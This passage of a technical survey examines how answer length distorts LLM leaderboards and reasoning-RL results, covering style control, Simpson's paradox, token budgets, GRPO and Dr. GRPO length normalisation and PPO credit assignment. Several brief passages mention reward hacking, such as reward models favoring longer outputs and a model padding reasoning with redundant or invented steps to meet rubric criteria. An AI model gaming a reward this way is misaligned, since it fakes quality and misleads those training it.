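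Length mattered far more than any formatting feature. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. *Chatbot Arena*, from the third-party tracker LLM Reference, listed the style-controlled text ranking as the default view in late October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

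The effect of length on votes depends on the type of task. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes on text answers from April to July 2025, style effects were fairly stable over time. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the effects were different for answers based on web search. In August 2025, the site made the uncorrected ranking the default again for those answers while it studied the effects. A length coefficient estimated on ordinary chat is therefore not a reliable guide to how much length should count in other types of task.

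Researchers also apply this kind of correction to their own training runs. The automatic benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 has a built-in length correction. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that one trained model scored 20.40 on hard prompts without the correction and 17.30 with it, using the same answers and the same judge's decisions.

### When length is how the model reasons

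Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 50% to 70%, while its answers grow from 2,000 tokens to 8,000. To compare the original and trained models fairly, a researcher limits both to 2,000 tokens. The trained model reaches the limit partway through its reasoning, has to answer anyway, and gets 50% right, so the 20-point gain disappears at equal length.

This result is correct, but it answers a narrow question. Someone who can afford only 2,000 tokens per problem gains nothing from the training. It does not follow that the other 6,000 tokens were padding, because with them the model gets 20 more problems in every 100 right. Running both models at both limits gives a fuller picture:

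| | 2,000-token limit | 8,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| Trained model | 50% correct | 70% correct |

In this version the starting model does no better with the higher limit, because it stops after 2,000 tokens anyway. To find out whether it could have benefited from more tokens, the researcher would have to make it keep working. If it then also reached 70%, training had mainly taught the model not to stop so early. If it repeated itself and stayed at 50%, training had taught the model to use the extra tokens well. A comparison at 2,000 tokens alone would show no difference between the starting and trained models in either case.

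A regression with a length term can introduce the same error even without a cut-off. If the trained model's long answers are right more often, the regression may attribute that success to length and then subtract it. Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, which affects the judge's verdict. Their method keeps the model's direct effect and discards the effect through length, which they call undesirable. That is a reasonable assumption about chat answers, but the regression can't test it. Li and colleagues concede a similar limitation in their analysis of Arena, which does not account for the possibility that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

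A second scorer can sometimes help. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers disabled a direction in a Gemma model's internal activations that they had linked to empathy. The model's answers then averaged 66 words, compared with 100 when they disabled random directions instead. A language model acting as judge gave the shorter answers lower empathy scores, but much of that drop disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. A classifier whose scores did not rise with length also scored the answers lower, and that drop remained after the adjustment. The researchers therefore based their claim on the classifier, but warned that the intervention may have changed the answers in other ways that adjusting for length would not catch.

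### Hard problems draw long answers

A simple plot of accuracy against length can mislead even when answers are graded against an answer key instead of by a judge, because models write more on problems they find hard. Suppose a model answers one easy problem and one hard problem 100 times each.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 72 of 90 correct (80%) | 9 of 10 correct (90%) |
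| Hard problem | 2 of 10 correct (20%) | 27 of 90 correct (30%) |
| Both together | 74 of 100 correct (74%) | 36 of 100 correct (36%) |

On each problem, the long answers are right ten percentage points more often than the short ones. In the pooled data, they are right 38 points less often, because most of the long answers are attempts at the hard problem. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

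Real data show a similar effect, though the reversal is less clean. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers per problem from two small reasoning models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation between length and accuracy was about −0.7 for both models. Wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. These results are consistent with long reasoning making models fail, but they don't establish it.

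To control for difficulty, Su and colleagues sorted the ten answers to each problem by length, then calculated the accuracy of all the shortest answers, all the second-shortest, and so on. Each group contains one answer to every problem, so the groups are equally hard. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at the second- or fourth-shortest answer. In the other, the shortest answers were the most accurate. A little extra length often went with higher accuracy, but the longest answers did worse than shorter answers to the same problems.

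Length itself may not have caused that decline, for two reasons. First, Su and colleagues stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000, so many of the longest attempts probably reached the limit before giving a result. Second, the length of each attempt depends on what the model writes. If it makes a mistake early on, it may use thousands of tokens trying to correct it, and then the mistake causes both the length and the wrong answer. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes differences in difficulty but not the effect of these mistakes.

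Difficulty can also distort a length-controlled win rate. AlpacaEval has only one answer per model for each instruction, so the regression has to estimate the length coefficient by comparing answers to different instructions. If a model writes short answers where it is weak, the regression may attribute the losses to shortness. Dubois and colleagues exploited this deliberately by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the simplest form of the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, as if the truncated answers would have been good at full length. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

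### When the lengths barely overlap

All of these methods need answers of similar length from both models. If one model nearly always writes 300 tokens and the other 900, few answers can be compared directly. Sorting answers into length buckets makes this shortage visible, because most buckets contain answers from only one model. A regression still gives an estimate, but it does so by extending a curve into a range where it has no data, so the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape.

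Dubois and colleagues found this problem in a simpler correction, which averages a model's win rate when its answer is longer than the baseline's with its win rate when its answer is shorter. If either group is small, a few answers can determine half the score. The same truncation trick raised the win rate by about 41 points under this correction and by 8.5 points under their own method.

Overlap in length isn't enough either, because training changes which problems get answers of a given length. Suppose a starting model writes 400 tokens on every problem and solves 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, or 60% overall. After training, it solves the same share of each half but writes 800 tokens on the hard problems. At 400 tokens, the trained model now scores 90%, because all its answers of that length are to easy problems, while the starting model scores 60% on easy and hard problems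 together. The comparison shows a 30-point gain even though accuracy didn't change on either half.

### Four designs

"Equal length" can therefore refer to quite different comparisons.

| What the researcher holds equal | What the comparison estimates | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length bucket: answers from both models that happen to be about as long | The gain among answers of lengths that both models write | The two models' answers in a bucket may be to different problems |
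| Problem: longer and shorter answers to the same question | How accuracy varies with length once difficulty is fixed | A mistake can cause both the extra length and the wrong answer |
| Token budget: both models must finish within the same limit | Which model does better at a given cost | A low limit cuts off a model that needs more room |
| Trained length: both training runs end with similar average lengths | What a change in training adds beyond its effect on length | The method used to match the lengths can itself change quality |

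The non-length reward gain for the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD runs was calculated using the bucket design. The weaknesses described above therefore apply when that gain is used to estimate how much the answers improved. Matching on the problem as well as the length would remove one of those weaknesses but require many more samples.

Because the researcher sets the token budget, it cannot be a by-product of an early mistake. But the method of enforcing the budget affects what it measures. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) used prompts that asked for fewer than 50 words on mathematics problems and fewer than 10 on reading comprehension. Stating the limit in the prompt lets a model use a shorter method, which is not possible if its output is cut off without warning. The experiment also used only the 115 problems on which larger models had done worse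 than smaller ones, so its results do not indicate how a word limit would affect large models on ordinary problems, where they may well need more words.

Training models to give responses of equal length comes closest to isolating the effect of a new training method, but it takes the most compute because it requires at least one additional training run. Park and colleagues did something similar for DPO. They compared their corrected models with ordinary ones whose responses were equally short because a stronger constraint kept them close to the reference model. That constraint also limits what a model can learn, so the corrected models may have done better partly because they were freer to change.

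### A method that also triples the length

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate a training method from its effect on length. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The paper's version, MCPO, adjusts this using the gap between the two most probable next tokens, and treats a small gap as a sign of uncertainty. In an answer with a positive advantage, a token chosen when the gap is small gets up to four times as much credit as one chosen when it is large. In an answer with a negative advantage, the small-gap token gets as little as a quarter of the penalty. The average over each answer stays the same.

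The researchers trained two small models with both methods and tested them on 297 competition problems. They repeated the comparison with different samples of training problems.

| | GRPO | MCPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B, average accuracy | 29.40% | 35.95% |
| MiniCPM5-2B, average length | 1,208 tokens | 3,275 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B, average accuracy | 23.04% | 27.79% |
| Qwen3-4B, average length | 1,621 tokens | 3,697 tokens |

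MCPO won all eight paired comparisons, five with MiniCPM and three with Qwen. But runs with longer answers also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 across the ten MiniCPM runs. Two of the GRPO runs ended with short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens, although training allowed up to 10,240. MCPO's two largest gains, 9.5 and 7.6 points, came against these two runs. Liu and colleagues state that part of the improvement may come from avoiding such short answers, and that their experiments do not separate the effect of the new credit rule from that of the added length.

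Adjusting for each run's average length would not settle the question, because the GRPO and MCPO averages don't overlap. The GRPO runs with MiniCPM averaged between 652 and 2,264 tokens, and the MCPO runs between 2,812 and 4,066. Individual answers probably do overlap in length, but comparing them within length buckets would favor MCPO. On the very hard HMMT problems, the GRPO models averaged about 1,300 tokens and the MCPO models about 4,900, so MCPO's answers of around 1,300 tokens must come mostly from easier problems.

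Liu and colleagues controlled for difficulty in a separate analysis. They grouped the problems by how often GRPO solved them, using half of its samples for the grouping and the other half for the comparison, so that a lucky or unlucky streak could not affect both. MCPO gained about 12 points on problems that GRPO solved some of the time, but only about one point on those it solved more than three quarters of the time. The benefit is therefore largest where more careful work could help, which fits either explanation.

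Giving both methods the same token limit helps the comparison only partly. In the test, models trained with either method could write up to 16,384 tokens, so the GRPO models could have written longer answers but didn't. A limit of 1,200 tokens would cut off most of MCPO's answers, much as the 2,000-token limit did in the invented example.

The remaining option is to match the trained length, and Liu and colleagues list a length-matched GRPO run among the experiments still to do. If GRPO models that wrote 3,300 tokens caught up with MCPO, the credit rule's advantage would come from longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect such a link, because close calls may often begin new lines of reasoning, which lighter penalties would preserve. This result would make the method less novel, but the gain would still not be reward hacking, because the reward came from checking final answers, with a deduction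 for very long responses, and did not favor length itself.

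## What grows along with length in reasoning training?

Padding does not raise a reward that comes from checking final answers. Yet the best-known reasoning models wrote longer responses as they trained, and their developers took this as a sign that the models were learning to reason at greater length. Accuracy also improved, but accuracy and length can rise together without one causing the other. Researchers have since examined what the extra tokens contain, and in one experiment they trained models to write additional tokens with no content.

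### Two well-known curves

The standard example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek-AI trained it with GRPO directly from a base model, which had only learned to continue text, without first showing it worked solutions. The reward checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was inside the required tags. DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward models in this run because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response to the training problems grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

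*MiniMax-M1* (MiniMax, 2025) reports a similar pattern with longer responses. The 456-billion-parameter model was trained on examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, its average responses on AIME and on a set of coding problems passed 20,000 tokens, and its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. The paper describes the correlation between length and accuracy as strong and treats it as a reason to train for even longer reasoning.

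Both models clearly got better at these problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses contribute almost nothing, and there is no judge to favor long solutions. It is less clear whether the added length caused the improvement. Training changes the whole model at once, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same steps will correlate strongly. The answers could have grown longer for a separate reason, such as the way the loss is calculated.

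At step 8,200 of 10,400 in the DeepSeek run, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. This jump is more informative than the smooth curves because it suggests that some problems needed more room than the old limit allowed. However, we can learn little from it about the thousands of tokens the model had already added. We would also need a parallel run with the old limit to know how much accuracy would have risen anyway.

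MiniMax also raised its limit in stages, from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, and released one model at 40,000 and another at 80,000. The later model scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, against 83.3% for the earlier one, and 65.0% against 62.3% on the coding problems. It did worse on a test of handling retail customers' requests with software tools, scoring 63.5% against 67.8%. The later model had also trained for more steps and on harder problems, so the higher limit may not explain its gains.

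Some of the added length was not reasoning. As MiniMax raised the length limit, wrong answers lengthened much faster than right ones, and the later parts of long outputs became garbled. The developers blamed the combination of GRPO's advantage calculation and their loss, and then changed the loss. They also began stopping any response once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, which usually meant the model was repeating itself.

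### Ten models, almost the same training

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and examined how their answers changed. Each model trained with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems, writing eight answers per problem of up to 8,192 tokens each. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The loss did not divide by each answer's length, so that known source of length growth was absent.

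The training was nearly identical, but weaker models got easier problems and simpler prompts because harder problems or more complex prompts tended to make training break down. Differences between the models may therefore partly reflect the problems they trained on.

All ten models became more accurate, and nine of them wrote longer answers. However, Zeng and colleagues considered average length a superficial measure because it mixes finished answers with answers cut off at the maximum length. They therefore also tracked the clip ratio, which is the share of answers cut off, and the average stopped length, which is the average length of answers that ended normally. (Papers on PPO and GRPO also use "clip ratio" for an unrelated limit on each training update.)

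For example, suppose a model writes 100 answers with a limit of 8,000 tokens. At first, 90 of them end after 500 tokens and 10 run to the limit, so the average is 1,250 tokens. Later, 80 end after 500 tokens and 20 run to the limit, so the average is 2,000. Average length has risen by 60% because the clip ratio has doubled from 10% to 20%, while the stopped length is still 500 tokens.

Stopped length can also mislead, because it leaves out the longest answers, so the two numbers are most useful together. If a model learned to finish solutions in 7,000 tokens that used to overrun the limit, those solutions would now count towards the stopped length and raise it, even though the model had become more concise.

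In most of the ten runs, the clip ratio stayed below 5% while the stopped length rose steadily, so the finished answers got longer. The table shows five runs that turned out differently. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Accuracy before and after | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Longer, with far more verification and backtracking |
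| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | From about 300 tokens to over 1,200, with more verification and more working through of cases |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Somewhat longer, with little change in how the model reasoned |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% → 59.5% | Finished answers about as long as before |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% → 18.6% | Many ran to the limit in gibberish |

Average length can be very misleading, as it was for Mistral-7B-v0.1. The model's average-length curve looked much like those of the other models, but its clip ratio was high and its stopped length fluctuated. Zeng and colleagues read the responses and found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Accuracy still rose, mostly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where it went from 21.2% to 75.0%. To score 75%, the model must have finished at least three quarters of those answers properly, so the accuracy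 gain and the growth in length probably came largely from different answers.

Length also grew when training failed. Mistral-7B's answers became much longer without becoming more accurate when it trained on the hardest problems, which it almost never solved. The same happened to Llama-3.1-8B when researchers deducted a point for answers in the wrong format, and to Mistral-Small-24B in runs with too few answers per problem. None of these rewards favored length, so longer answers can be a sign that training has stopped working rather than a sign of reward hacking or better reasoning.

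### What the longer answers contained

To find out what the models were doing with the extra tokens, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o read the models' solutions to olympiad problems and label four reasoning behaviors, adapted from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues' *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). The behaviors were verification (checking a result along the way), backtracking (dropping an approach after finding an error), subgoal setting (splitting the problem into smaller steps), and enumeration (working through the possible cases). They then calculated the share of answers that contained each behavior.

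Mistral-Small-24B changed the most. The share of its answers with verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50%. In one example, the trained model substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that it doesn't satisfy the conditions, and tries another, which is correct. The base model doesn't check its solution. Training also did more than make the model choose the best of the answers it could already give. On three benchmarks, the trained model's accuracy with one attempt eventually exceeded the share of problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts.

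Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, already showed these behaviors often before training, and training hardly changed how often they did so. Their answers grew slowly, and their accuracy rose by 15 and 16 percentage points. The two smallest Qwen models mainly learned to set subgoals, which they did four to five times as often as before. Longer answers came with different changes in different models, and the larger Qwen models showed little measured change in reasoning style. Those larger models may have done more of what they already did, or done it better.

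The share of answers labeled as containing a behavior can rise just because longer answers have more places for it to occur, even if the model checks its work no more often per thousand tokens. GPT-4o was also instructed to look actively for beneficial behaviors, which may have led it to label too many answers as containing them. These effects are probably too small to explain a rise from almost nothing to half of all answers. But a check may appear in an answer without changing the result.

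Counting particular words is an even weaker method. *DeepSeek-R1* points to a sudden increase in the word "wait" when the model reflected on its work, which the developers called an "aha moment". Zeng and colleagues tested this method on DeepSeek-Math-7B by counting seven words and phrases, including "wait", "recheck" and "try again". The count stayed low throughout training, while GPT-4o labeled more and more reasoning behavior. When the researchers read the answers, they found real checks that used none of the keywords, such as recalculating an intermediate result. Presumably, a model can also write "wait" without checking anything.

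Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the clearest evidence that accuracy can rise without longer reasoning. It gained 22 percentage points, about as many as Mistral-Small-24B, while its stopped length stayed roughly the same. Its average length fluctuated, mainly because the clip ratio changed. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model can handle only about 4,000 tokens, which left it little room to write more, and that it was already good at the kind of problem it trained on. They suspect that harder problems would have lengthened its answers.

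Some of that gain may have come from better presentation rather than better mathematics. Before training, this specialized model solved 65.5% of the GSM8K problems, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.2%. A mathematics model is unlikely to be that much worse at grade-school arithmetic, so it may have lost points by failing to stop or to put its answer in the place the grading program checked. Reinforcement learning can correct such faults quickly. Other base models' early gains may also come partly from learning to finish an answer properly.

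### Extra tokens with nothing in them

Labels can show that a behavior became more common, but not that it helped. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether behaviors help by changing how models reasoned before reinforcement learning began. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

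The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Before this training, Qwen already showed verification, backtracking and the other behaviors more often than Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether those habits explained the difference by first training Llama on example solutions, a step they call priming, and then repeating the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions that contained reasoning, which used verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the target to the given numbers).

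| What Llama learned from before reinforcement learning | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No examples | About 30% |
| Examples with an empty chain of thought | About 30–35% |
| Examples with placeholder tokens, as long as the reasoning examples | About 30–35% |
| Examples with all four reasoning behaviors | As good as Qwen or better |
| Examples with the four behaviors but wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |

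The placeholder examples served as a control. They were as long as the reasoning examples but contained no reasoning, and Llama performed about as well as it would have without them. Length alone was therefore not enough. The examples with wrong answers rule out the possibility that Llama had simply learned correct solutions from Claude. Llama needed a habit of checking and trying again, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

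Models primed with all four behaviors verified and backtracked more as reinforcement learning went on, but set subgoals and worked backward less. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that training amplifies the behaviors that help and suppresses the others. A reward for correct answers would have this effect, since it reinforces whatever often appears in successful attempts. The answers grow longer because checking a result and trying another approach use tokens.

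Gandhi and colleagues matched the lengths of the priming examples, not of the answers after reinforcement learning, so the final comparison does not control for length. Placeholder tokens are also an extreme case. Ordinary working of the same length, without any checking, would have been a stricter test of whether checking mattered. Countdown also suits trial and error unusually well because confirming a solution takes only a few sums, whereas for many other problems, checking an answer is about as hard as finding it.

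Two further results suggest that the finding isn't specific to these examples. In one, the researchers gave Llama additional training on mathematical web pages instead of Countdown solutions, selecting the pages to contain more of the four behaviors. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. In the other, Zeng and colleagues first trained Mistral-Small-24B to imitate short worked solutions. This gave it a better start, but after 500 steps of imitation it ended reinforcement learning with lower accuracy, shorter answers and less verification than without this stage. Imitating general chat answers did similar harm, and after 4,000 steps the model's best average accuracy was 34.0%, compared with 49.6% without imitation.

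### More reward from shorter answers

If longer answers in these runs were a by-product of useful habits, models that already write too much should write less as they improve. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) observed this in *CodeReasoner*, where they trained models to predict what a short Python program will output, or which input would produce a given output. They first trained the models to imitate a larger model's step-by-step reasoning, and then ran GRPO. A correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or one that exceeded the 4,096-token limit earned nothing.

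During GRPO, the average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8, the average answer became shorter, and the clip ratio fell from about 35% to 5%. Answers became shorter even though the loss was divided by answer length, which tends to make wrong answers longer. According to Tang and colleagues, the imitation stage had taught the models to question and correct themselves but not when to stop. In one example, a model kept switching between a string and a list as the missing input and never gave an answer.

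The clip ratio allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from finishing on time. An average reward of 0.6 out of 2 means that 30% of answers were correct at the start. Since 65% finished within the limit, about 46% of the finished answers were correct. At the end, 95% finished and 90% of all answers were correct, so about 95% of the finished ones were correct. If the model had only learned to finish on time, with 46% of finished answers still correct, overall accuracy would have risen to about 44%. Most of the gain to 90% therefore came from better answers. The estimate is crude, because the answers that overran at first were probably for harder programs.

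Tang and colleagues also found that the model still needed to reason through the program after training had removed surplus text from its reasoning. Across eight tests, the fully trained seven-billion-parameter model averaged 77.1%, compared with 61.0% for the version trained only by imitation. A variant that had to answer without reasoning averaged 48.9%, worse than the original model's 59.0%.

The task may matter as well as the starting point. Tang and colleagues cite another group that trained a model only to write code and also saw its answers get shorter. In mathematics, Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's answers became shorter when it trained on the easiest problems. Its final accuracy was lower than after training on harder problems, so shorter answers do not always mean more efficient reasoning.

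### When a judge also scores the reasoning

In all these examples from mathematics and code, the reward depended on the final answer and sometimes its format. Many training runs now add other kinds of reward, which can bring back the incentive to write more. MiniMax used reward models for open-ended tasks in the same run that trained its model on mathematics. *MiniMax-M1* reports that these reward models gave higher scores to longer outputs regardless of how good the reasoning was, and that attempts to correct them before training often failed. MiniMax instead watched for answers that became longer without becoming better, and recalibrated the reward model whenever it found them.

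Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, combined a check on the final answer with a judge that scored the reasoning itself. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro listened to the recording, wrote a set of criteria for good reasoning and decided which of them each answer met. It also added new criteria as training went on, and the software dropped any that all eight answers to a question met or all eight failed. The total reward was

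$$R=R_{\text{out}}+\gamma R_{\text{rub}}+\delta\left(1-\frac{|o|}{L}\right)$$

Here *R*_out depends on whether the final answer is correct and in the right format, and *R*_rub is the weighted share of criteria met. In the last term, |*o*| is the number of tokens in the reasoning and *L* is a fixed reference length. The constants γ and δ weight the criteria and the length deduction.

Longer reasoning can meet more criteria, and Yu and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this with redundant, circular or invented reasoning. The third term, a length deduction, favors brevity and on its own would be highest for no reasoning at all. They report that with all the terms combined, the reasoning settled at a stable length, neither collapsing nor growing without bound. When the deduction had too little weight, the model wrote overlong reasoning to meet more criteria, and when it had too much,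 the reasoning became too compressed and accuracy fell.

The table shows how accuracy changed on three audio benchmarks as the researchers added parts of the reward.

| Reward | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Final answer and format only | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| With criteria for the reasoning | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| With criteria and the length deduction | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

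Most of the improvement on MMAU and MMAR came from checking final answers, and scoring the reasoning added about two points on each benchmark. The length deduction then added between 0.6 and 1.2 points, which could be chance, since two of the benchmarks have 1,000 questions and the third has 5,000. Still, the deduction didn't lower accuracy, which it should have done if the longer reasoning had been useful.

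## Can the training objective lengthen answers by itself?

The training objective can lengthen answers even when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The loss formula turns that reward into an adjustment to each token's probability, and in many training programs the size of the adjustment depends on the answer's length. Researchers broadly agree that this can happen, but they disagree about which part of the formula is responsible, and nobody has a general figure for how much of the growth in real runs it explains.

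### What dividing by length does

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of *G* answers and adjusts the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j}\min\Big(\rho_{j,k}A_j,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{j,k},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_j\Big),\qquad A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

*n_j* is the number of tokens in answer *j*, and *R_j* is its reward. The ratio ρ compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated the answer, and the clip function keeps that ratio in a narrow band, as in PPO. The advantage *A_j* is the answer's reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer has the same advantage. Some versions also subtract a KL penalty.

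Length enters through the factor 1/*n_j*, which averages over the tokens of each answer before the formula averages over answers. This is length normalisation.

Suppose a group contains two right answers, one 100 tokens long and one 1,000, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The table shows the weight on each token and on the whole answer, first with GRPO's division by answer length and then with division by a constant 1,000. It leaves out 1/*G*, which is the same for every answer.

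| Answer | Own length: each token | Own length: whole answer | Constant: each token | Constant: whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.1 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +1 | +0.001 | +1 |

Under GRPO, if one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens gets a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages short mistakes more than long ones, and wrong answers tend to get longer. If both answers are right, each token of the shorter one gets ten times as much reinforcement, so right answers tend to get shorter.

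If seven of eight answers are wrong, the division mainly favors the longer mistakes, while if seven are right, it mainly favors the shorter solutions. The pressure toward length should therefore be strongest on problems the model usually fails.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They started from the gradient of the expected reward, which shows how to change the model to increase its average reward. This gradient sums over tokens without dividing by the answer's length or by the standard deviation of the rewards, so Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. In the code, a constant such as the maximum answer length replaces the answer's own length.

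Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. With four right answers out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. With one right answer out of eight, it is 0.33, so the division triples them. GRPO thus gives extra weight to problems the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each loss, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. At first, answers grew longer under both losses as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO but stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were much shorter. A Llama model with additional training on mathematical text showed a similar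 difference. Under GRPO, its accuracy and answer length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning.

Dr. GRPO's loss does not divide by each answer's length, so length normalisation can't explain the early growth under that method. The later growth under GRPO probably comes from length normalisation. But Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to length normalisation alone.

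Switching from GRPO to PPO may not avoid the problem. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined do (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). SimpleRL-Zero was an earlier project by Zeng and colleagues, separate from their ten-model experiments. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. The division is therefore a possible cause of the length growth in some early PPO reports, as it is under GRPO.

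*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier. Some developers still use its constant divisor, as *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) does in training a perception model.

### When every answer is wrong

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning lengthens answers for a more general reason. They begin with the average lengths of right and wrong answers, including these on the benchmark MATH-500:

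| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 tokens | 11,519 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 tokens | 10,436 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 tokens | 815 tokens |
| Phi-4 | 529 tokens | 1,107 tokens |

These differences don't show what caused the length, because answers to hard problems tend to be both long and wrong. The stronger part of the argument concerns how PPO calculates its loss.

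PPO usually assigns credit to tokens through generalised advantage estimation. This method calculates each change in the additional network's prediction of the reward still to come and, at the end, the difference between the actual reward and the last prediction. A token's advantage is the sum of these differences from that point on, each multiplied by a factor λ for every token of distance. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the final difference has 36% of its full weight at a distance of 20 tokens and 0.6% at 100, so the reward for an answer mainly affects the advantages of its last few dozen tokens.

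Adding up this credit gives about *R*/(1−λ), or 20*R*, for any long answer, where *R* is the final difference. Averaging over the answer's *T* tokens then gives a loss of approximately

$$L_{\text{avg}}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus the contribution of the earlier differences. If a wrong answer has *R* = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. For a right answer, the sign is reversed, and the shorter answer has the lower loss.

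Fatemi and colleagues tested this with PPO on four olympiad problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B never solved in many attempts. Every answer got the same reward of −0.5, yet the answers grew longer during training while the loss fell. Higher reward or accuracy can't explain the growth, because longer answers had neither.

The growth in length is better evidence than the fall in the loss, because a loss that divides by length tends to shrink when answers grow, whatever makes them grow. PPO also works by changing token probabilities, not by comparing loss values to pick a length. In a wrong answer, the penalty is largest on the last tokens, including the marker that ends the response. Training can lengthen answers more directly by making that marker less likely.

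The derivation is also limited by its assumption that *R* has the same sign as the reward. If the additional network learned to predict −0.5 exactly, *R* would be zero and this pressure would disappear. The main term also shrinks as answers grow, but the error bound for the earlier differences doesn't, so the result guarantees less for very long answers.

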